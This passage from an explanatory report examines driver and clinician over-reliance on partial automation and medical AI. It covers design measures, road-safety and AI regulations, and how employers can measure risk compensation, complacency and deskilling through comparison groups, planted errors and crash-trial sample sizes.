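If cooperative steering keeps people involved, turning on the automation should reduce drivers' willingness to steer by a smaller amount in Fords and Nissans than in Teslas and GM cars. Ford owners were just as willing to steer with the automation on, but willingness fell about as much among Nissan owners as among Tesla and GM owners. This comparison is rough because the questions about driving with the automation on and off offered slightly different answer choices. It still suggests that something particular to Ford or its customers contributed to the overall result.

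For all four makes, most owners believed their system stayed on when they steered, so any effect of the design probably comes more from habit than from understanding. Mueller suggests in IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) that drivers may avoid intervening because it is "a pain to reactivate the system again and again".

The evidence that cooperative steering itself keeps drivers involved is weak to moderate. It isn't enough alone, since BlueCruise has it and was on in both of the fatal Ford crashes. It may help most when drivers already have their hands on the wheel. Mueller and colleagues cite studies in which drivers with their hands on the wheel responded faster and corrected more gently.

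The main drawback is that many owners don't want to steer. In each group, 66% to 76% preferred to let the system handle things, and 13% to 18% preferred to be involved. IIHS's *Consumers want safeguards with partial automation* describes an earlier survey in which consumers in general seemed to favor features that kept them engaged. Regular users may have grown used to doing less, or people who want to do less may be more likely to become regular users.

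### Showing limits where they apply

People can use a system for a long time without learning what it can do. In a survey by Mueller and colleagues, 59% of owners with GM's hands-free system and 46% of those with Ford's thought their system wasn't designed for extended hands-free driving. By contrast, 45% of Tesla owners and 38% of Nissan owners thought their systems allowed them to take their hands off the wheel for at least 30 seconds, although both systems required hands on the wheel.

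Showing a system's limit when it matters could work better than explaining it in a manual. A car could warn the driver that it may not react to stopped vehicles at the current speed, and a clinical program could show that a diagnosis depends on a missing test. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, physicians scored 7.6 points higher when they saw a model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each piece of advice. The evidence is moderate because the trial was randomized but used written cases and didn't test the two aids separately.

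A signal that marks doubtful advice can also make people trust everything else too much. At Penda, physicians still found a treatment error in about a third of visits where the final check was green. And a system can display only the limits its designers know about or its software can detect.

Where a system's limits are clear, designers can prevent it from operating beyond them. IIHS's *Automated systems need stronger safeguards to keep drivers focused on the road* recommends built-in limits that prevent drivers from using partial automation on unsuitable roads or in unsafe conditions. Drivers then don't have to remember the limits, but they lose the system on some roads where it might have worked.

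### Scheduled practice without AI

Regular practice without AI could preserve skills and show people how much they have come to rely on it, but the evidence is indirect. The airline pilots in NASA's simulator could still control the aircraft by hand, but struggled to navigate without the flight computer, a skill they no longer practiced. Those results suggest which skills pilots need to practice, but not how often. The Norwegian endoscopists' results suggest that some groups may need little practice, at least after using AI for a short period.

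Endoscopists who practice without AI on real patients may miss adenomas they would have found with it. If AI raises the share of colonoscopies in which endoscopists find an adenoma by 8 percentage points, doing one in ten without it would mean finding adenomas in about eight fewer patients per 1,000. Practicing on recorded cases or simulators avoids this, but people may try harder when they know a session is a test. Simulators also let pilots practice handling failures that would be too dangerous to stage in flight.

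### Keep people watching, or change the task?

All these measures assume that people can stay careful if the design helps them. The opposing view is that nobody can keep watching a reliable system for long, so urging or forcing people to watch is the wrong approach. IIHS researchers partly agree. They note that drivers find it harder to stay focused as automation becomes "more sophisticated and reliable", but they conclude that cars need stronger safeguards.

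Several findings support the opposing view. Drivers in Greenlee and colleagues' simulator got worse at recognizing hazards as the drive went on. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency affects experts and that practice doesn't cure it. Some drivers in Victor and colleagues' research watched a hazard ahead but expected the car to deal with it, so better eye tracking would not have helped them.

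Crash data also support letting machines act alone in some situations. Cars with automatic emergency braking hit the car ahead about half as often as cars without it, while partial automation has shown little further benefit. With emergency braking, people still drive and the system intervenes only when their driving fails, whereas partial automation takes over the activity that keeps drivers alert and leaves them to watch.

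But removing the person altogether makes sense only if the machine alone is safer than the two together. In the earlier example, the AI alone misses 19% of hazards, but with even a relaxed person added, the two together miss only 2.9%, if their misses are independent. Without that person, missed hazards would increase more than sixfold. The AI would have to become much better, or be used only in conditions where it has few blind spots, before removing the person made sense.

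Designers can also change the task without removing the person. In the Swedish screening trial, for example, AI decided which mammograms needed a second radiologist, and screening still found more cancers. Sending people only the suspicious cases would go further and could help them stay alert, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. But on Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' list, where half of the women had cancer, radiologists reading without AI recalled a third of the healthy women.

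Mueller and colleagues describe a similar debate among driving researchers. Some think that very capable systems make drivers complacent, while others think they are safer because they behave predictably. Mueller and colleagues suggest that shared control could satisfy both groups, because the system would be capable and the driver would still contribute regularly.

A machine should act without waiting for a person in a brief emergency that it can recognize reliably. If it can do a whole task safely under defined conditions, designers should not ask people to supervise it under those conditions, but they should make sure that it can stop safely when the conditions end. It is better to keep people engaged where the machine misses things that they can catch, as with partial automation on today's roads and most medical diagnosis. Even then, people are more likely to keep doing an active part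 of the task than to keep watching for hours with nothing to do.

### What road-safety rules require

Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) scores a car on how well it assists the driver and on how well it keeps the driver engaged, and counts only the lower score. A car with 90 points for assistance and 60 for engagement therefore gets 60. The car can also earn points in a separate score for safety backup, for example by refusing to start assisted driving when a sensor is blocked or by steering itself to a safe stop when the driver stops responding.

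The engagement score also covers several of the measures above. A car earns the most points for shared steering if the driver can steer around a pothole with little extra force and lane centering stays on. It can earn a bonus for locking the driver out of assisted driving for the rest of the trip after three distractions within 30 minutes. It earns no points for detecting hands on the wheel if its sensors measure only turning force. Names that include "auto" or "pilot" also earn no points.

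Some provisions are more lenient. During assisted driving in undemanding conditions, a carmaker may extend the limit for a single long glance from 3 seconds to 4.5. That could reduce annoying warnings on an empty road, but it allows longer glances when drivers tend to pay less attention. In the general driver-monitoring test, once the driver has acknowledged a distraction warning, the car may stop giving them for the rest of the journey if it also makes its emergency systems more sensitive.

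Euro NCAP's phone test also excludes phones held in the central part of the driver's view through the windshield, though it includes those held on the upper left and right of the steering wheel. The driver in the Philadelphia crash apparently held her phone in that central area, so a car could pass the test and still fail to detect this kind of phone use.

ETSC's *Euro NCAP* (2026) notes that the program is voluntary. Carmakers supply much of the evidence on driver monitoring, and laboratories check a sample of it. These checks can show that a monitor detects a scripted glance, but not that owners still watch the road after a month of use.

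UN Regulation 171, which is binding in countries that apply it, sets the conditions for approving driver control assistance systems, which assist with steering and speed while the driver remains responsible. The car must monitor whether the driver is engaged, escalate its warnings if not, and bring itself to a controlled stop if the driver still doesn't respond. The regulation also bars manufacturers from misleading customers about what a system can do. The United States doesn't apply UN vehicle regulations, so American drivers depend on national rules and carmakers' own choices.

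### What AI and medical-device rules require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, monitor it and "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output (European Commission, *Article 14*).

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union amended the law in July 2026 and postponed them to December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the law, and to August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A product already on the market by the relevant date can stay on sale without meeting them as long as its design doesn't change significantly. Image-reading software that a hospital buys in 2029 might therefore still be exempt.

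Article 14 won't apply directly to AI in cars and aircraft, because the act leaves those to their own safety laws, which are due to adopt similar requirements. Truck coaching could fall under the earlier date if an employer uses it to evaluate drivers, because employment is among the listed uses, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. But the person overseeing such a system would usually be a manager, so Article 14 would address a manager who trusts the scores too much rather than a driver who waits for an alert before braking.

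Making people aware of automation bias is also a modest goal. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A clinician may know about automation bias and still accept wrong advice because the clinic allows only five minutes per patient.

The US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance issued on January 29, explains which software for clinicians falls outside the definition of a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on it. It also must not analyze medical images, so software that reads mammograms or colonoscopy video remains a regulated device.

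FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how they built and tested the software, what data they used and how well it performed in studies. It also recommends that the software point out missing or unexpected patient data. Software for urgent decisions doesn't meet FDA's condition on independent review by clinicians, who are unlikely to have time for it. This fits the concern about automation bias under time pressure that JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* finds in FDA's 2026 guidance.

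The condition concerns what the software is intended to let clinicians do and doesn't require developers to measure whether clinicians review the advice in practice. In the Pakistani trial, physicians who received some wrong advice did worse than those who received no wrong advice, even though they had been trained to judge the advice.

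## How can an employer or regulator tell whether people are compensating?

To judge a coaching system, an employer can keep a comparison group, measure behavior that the system doesn't coach, and sometimes switch the system off. Counting alerts is easiest but less informative, because the count can fall while people stay just as much at risk.

### Why a fall in alerts is ambiguous

The number of alerts equals the number of risky acts multiplied by the share that the system detects. Suppose a fleet's drivers use their phones 125 times a week and the cameras detect 80% of this use, producing 100 alerts. Six months later there are 40 alerts. If the cameras still detect 80%, drivers now use their phones 50 times a week. But if drivers have learned to hold their phones low and the cameras detect 40%, they still use them 100 times a week, so phone use has fallen by 20% while alerts have fallen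 by 60%.

Some scores are easy to satisfy without paying more attention to the road. *Can Telematics Improve Driving Style?* (Cevolini, Morotti and colleagues, 2024) describes an insurance app that rates attention by how often the driver unlocks the phone per kilometer. A driver who unlocks it once and reads for the whole trip gets the same score as one who unlocks it once to check a single message.

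Phone alerts can't show whether drivers who put down their phones have started to speed instead. The riskiest people may also have left. Cevolini and colleagues cite a study of a US insurer in which 15% of monitored customers dropped out in weeks 11 and 12. Harsh braking then fell significantly, probably because the worse drivers had gone. An employer should therefore keep counting crashes for everyone who started using the system, even those who later stop.

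### What to measure

The employer needs a measure of the coached behavior that doesn't depend on the coaching system's detector. Reviewers can code randomly chosen minutes of video, including minutes when nothing triggered an alert, without knowing which drivers receive alerts. The employer also needs to measure anything else the system might have changed by accident.

| Measure | Truck coaching | AI that reads medical images |
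|---|---|---|
| Coached or assisted behavior | Phone use in random video samples | Detection of the growths the software usually marks |
| Other behavior | Speed, following distance, skipped breaks | Detection of growths it seldom marks |
| Attention | Glances at the road and mirrors | Eye movements and search time |
| Unassisted performance | Driving with alerts silenced | Examinations with the software off |
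| Real harm | Crashes and injuries, including other people's | Cancers that appear after a clear result |

Following distance is especially useful because radar can record it continuously. In *Behavior-Based Predictive Safety Analytics Phase II*, Miller, Sarkar and colleagues (2023) found that drivers who had a crash or near-crash spent 1.4% of their time less than half a second behind another vehicle, compared with 0.9% for other drivers.

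Before the trial starts, the employer should choose a few main measures and write down the expected gain. With 20 independent measures and no real effects, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look statistically significant.

### Four ways to make the comparison

Random assignment gives the clearest estimate of a system's overall effect, because the season and the economy affect both groups alike. The control group should carry the same recorder with its alerts silenced, much as Penda ran AI Consult silently for half of its clinical officers. Drivers at the same depot exchange tips, and a supervisor may start coaching both groups. Assigning whole sites instead of individuals avoids most of this but requires more people.

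**A staggered rollout** suits an employer that has already decided to install the system everywhere. Sites start in random order, and comparing them with those still waiting helps separate the system's effects from other changes over time. *How Much Is Too Much?* (Kalantari, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025) describes a European project that first recorded drivers without feedback, then added live warnings, then feedback after each trip and finally game-like features. With that sequence alone, an improvement in the last phase could come from the game-like features, months of practice or the time of year. Once the last site has started, no comparison group remains, so a staggered rollout can easily miss slow changes such as deskilling.

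An employer or regulator can withdraw the system and see what people do without it. The Virginia Tech truck study and the Polish colonoscopy centers both provided such a test, but it is more informative when people are randomly assigned to lose or keep the system. In *Understanding Behavioral Relapse in Driving*, Kontaxi and Yannis followed 31 drivers before, during and after feedback from a phone app, but had no control group.

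| | Before | With feedback | After feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone use while driving | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| Speeding while driving | 5.4% | 2.8% | 3.7% |
| Harsh brakes per 100 km | 16.9 | 14.5 | 16.7 |
| Harsh accelerations per 100 km | 6.7 | 6.9 | 8.0 |

After the feedback ended, drivers kept most of their improvement in phone use, about two thirds of their improvement in speeding and almost none in braking. Harsh acceleration ended 19% above its starting level, which might suggest that drivers shifted their risks. But the rate of harsh acceleration varied enormously, and the pandemic changed traffic during the study, which ran from July 2019 to March 2021. A group that kept the feedback would have helped show how much of the later change came from losing it.

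Employers shouldn't turn off emergency braking for a test. It is safer to silence coaching alerts, after telling drivers that this will happen but not when. A clinic can have a second person check the examinations done without AI.

**Planting AI errors in a simulator** tests whether people notice when the system fails. People who have used the AI at work for months do a long session in which it misses one hazard or gives one piece of wrong advice. Others face the same hazard or decision without AI. When the planted error is a missed hazard, the miss rate with AI estimates *h′* in the shared-vigilance model, and the miss rate without AI estimates *h*. Errors have to be rare, because people who catch several in an hour will check the AI more than they do at work.

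A test that compares how often people miss a hazard with and without AI can be fairly small. If 16% miss it alone and 34% miss it with AI, as with the defects in the circuit-board experiment, about 90 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But people are probably more careful in a simulator than on an ordinary shift, so a simulator test may understate the problem.

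### What the results would look like

Each explanation predicts a different pattern, relative to the comparison group.

| Explanation | With the system on | With the system off or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Coached behavior improves and nothing else gets worse | Most of the improvement remains |
| Risk compensation | People go faster, follow more closely or take other risks | The extra risk-taking fades once they know the protection has gone |
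| Displacement | The risk moves to where the system can't detect it | The risk moves back once monitoring ends |
| Complacency | People check less, but results may still look good | They miss more at first, then recover without retraining |
| Deskilling | Results may still look good | They do worse even when they try hard, and recover only with practice |

An employer can separate complacency from deskilling by telling people that the AI is off, asking them to check everything carefully, and testing them again a few weeks later. Someone who performs well when asked to concentrate hasn't lost the skill.

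The patterns can also occur together. A driver may learn to stay off the phone but check the mirrors less often, so a good result on one measure doesn't rule out a problem on another.

### How large a crash trial has to be

Suppose a fleet has 0.10 crashes per vehicle-year and its managers hope that coaching will cut this by 15%, to 0.085. If each vehicle travels 50,000 miles a year, 0.10 crashes per vehicle-year is two crashes per million miles. The camera maker Motive reports a slightly lower rate for transport and logistics fleets, according to CCJ's *Report shows driver behavior is top factor in collisions*. A 15% fall is also a realistic hope. Cevolini and colleagues cite a year-long fleet trial in which monitoring and feedback cut accidents by about 20% overall, though the fall was statistically significant in only some of the fleets.

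*Sample Size Rates*, a statistical reference sheet, gives the formula for the vehicle-years needed in each group:

(*z*₁ + *z*₂)²(*r*₁ + *r*₂)/(*r*₁ − *r*₂)²

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the two crash rates. For a two-sided 5% test, *z*₁ is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real, *z*₂ is 0.84. The result is 2.8² × 0.185/0.015², or about 6,450 vehicle-years in each group. The control group would have about 645 crashes and the coached group about 548.

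A fleet of 200 trucks is too small to run this trial alone. It would average 20 crashes a year, but chance could easily produce anything from 12 to 29, so the data wouldn't reveal the three that coaching prevented. The fleet would need to pool its data with other fleets, perhaps through an insurer.

The formula assumes that chance assigns each truck separately. If it assigns whole fleets, the trial has to be larger, because trucks in the same fleet share managers and routes. Barrett, Dawson and Ortmann, in *Interventions allocated to groups*, give the number of fleets needed in each group as

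1 + (*z*₁ + *z*₂)²[(*r*₁ + *r*₂)/*y* + *k*²(*r*₁² + *r*₂²)]/(*r*₁ − *r*₂)²

where *y* is the vehicle-years observed in each fleet and *k* is the standard deviation of the fleets' true crash rates divided by their average. The table uses *k* = 0.25, which means that most fleets have between half and one and a half times the average rate.

| Vehicle-years per fleet | Fleets in each group | Vehicle-years in each group |
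|---|---|---|
| 20 | 361 | 7,200 |
| 100 | 103 | 10,300 |
| 1,000 | 45 | 45,000 |

Many small fleets are therefore better than a few huge ones. A staggered rollout in five steps could need about 30% more fleets in total. But it also compares each fleet with its own past, so it can need fewer when fleets differ a lot.

Even a trial large enough to show a benefit would measure compensation poorly. Suppose engineers expected crashes to fall by 20% and the trial with 6,450 vehicle-years in each group found a 15% fall, so that Evans's *f* is −0.25. The 95% confidence interval for the fall would run from about 5% to 24%, so *f* could be anywhere from −0.75 to +0.2, even if the engineers' forecast were exactly right. The employer would know that coaching had reduced crashes, but would need the behavioral measures to judge whether drivers had offset part of the benefit by driving less carefully.

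### Near misses and hard braking as substitutes

Researchers often count near misses and hard braking instead of crashes because they are much more common. CCJ reports that Motive's AI records seven near-collisions for every collision. At that ratio, a trial could detect a 15% fall in near-collisions with about 920 vehicle-years in each group, compared with 6,450 for the same fall in collisions. But the smaller trial is useful only if fewer near-collisions mean fewer crashes.

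In the largest truck study, *The association between crashes and safety-critical events* (Cai, Yazdi and colleagues, 2021), drivers with more safety-critical events, such as hard braking, also had more crashes. The study covered 31,828 drivers at one company over an estimated 2.3 billion miles. Each additional hard brake per 10,000 miles was associated with 8.1% more crashes per mile. The increase was 3.3% for following too closely, 22.2% for activations of the collision-mitigation system and 50.4% for activations of the rollover-prevention system. If the link were causal, cutting hard brakes from five to three per 10,000 miles would prevent about 14% of crashes. However, drivers who brake hard may also speed or work on busier routes, and coaching them to brake gently wouldn't change either.

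Studies of roads are less relevant to coaching. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) found that road segments in California and Virginia with more hard braking also had more crashes, but a badly designed merge can cause both, whoever is driving. The relationship was also more than ten times as strong in Virginia as in California, so a fleet can't use the rate from one place to convert hard braking into expected crashes in another.

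Evidence is mixed on how closely individual drivers' near-crashes and hard braking track their crashes. Knipling notes in *Naturalistic Driving Events* that drivers' crash and near-crash rates had a correlation of only 0.21 in a study of 100 cars. Miller and colleagues found a much higher correlation, 0.79, between hard braking and a combined count of crashes and near-crashes. But events are often classified as near-crashes because the driver braked hard, so the two measures overlap.

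Hard braking is a particularly bad measure of complacency, because a driver who hasn't noticed a hazard doesn't brake. Neither driver braked in the two fatal BlueCruise crashes, for example. Knipling compared serious truck crashes with recorded safety-critical events and found that the truck driver made no attempt to avoid a collision in 44% of the crashes but only 1.5% of the events. In another study he cites, safety-critical events were 1.9 times as common when drivers seemed less tired. A fleet whose drivers had stopped watching the road could therefore record fewer hard brakes.

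More recent research supports a limited use of near misses. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026) rated 2,000 near-crashes by severity and compared them with real crashes and ordinary driving. It concluded that near-crashes are useful for studying events of moderate and high severity, but that the most extreme crashes need more research.

Coaching can also weaken any link between hard braking and risky driving. NIOSH points out that a hard brake may be the safest choice. If drivers lose points for every hard brake, some may hesitate when they need to brake hard. The threshold for counting a hard brake matters too. Kalantari and colleagues cite research in which changing it altered both the number of hard brakes and which drivers looked worst. An employer should fix the threshold before the trial and have reviewers check on video whether each event was a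 real near miss. Near misses can then give an early indication of more aggressive driving, but measuring vigilance still requires eye tracking or planted errors.

### Monitoring after deployment

A trial tests one version of a system, and an update can quickly change how people rely on it. Electrek reported that in December 2025 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said a new version of Full Self-Driving, a Level 2 system, allowed drivers to text "depending on context of surrounding traffic". Fortune (2025) pointed out that texting while driving is illegal in nearly every US state and that Tesla's Model Y manual tells drivers not to use their phones with Autopilot on. If an update allows more phone use before the car issues a warning, warnings can fall while phone use rises.

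Regulators can ask about such changes before crashes accumulate. In a letter to Tesla, NHTSA raised concerns about a feature that recommends turning on Full Self-Driving when the driver may not be able to supervise it continuously, and listed overreliance as one of the risks. Regulators could also require companies to report which version was running in each crash and how many miles people drive with each version, so that crash rates can be compared.

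An employer or manufacturer can give each major update to a random half of vehicles first, unless the update fixes an urgent danger, and compare driving in the two halves using random video samples. Running the new software on old recordings would show how much of any change in alerts comes from the detector rather than the drivers.

Updates that make the AI more accurate also need testing. Any drop in checking may take months to appear, so the employer should repeat the unassisted and planted-error tests both soon after the update and months later. It should decide in advance what result would lead it to change the alerts, add coaching or return to the earlier version.
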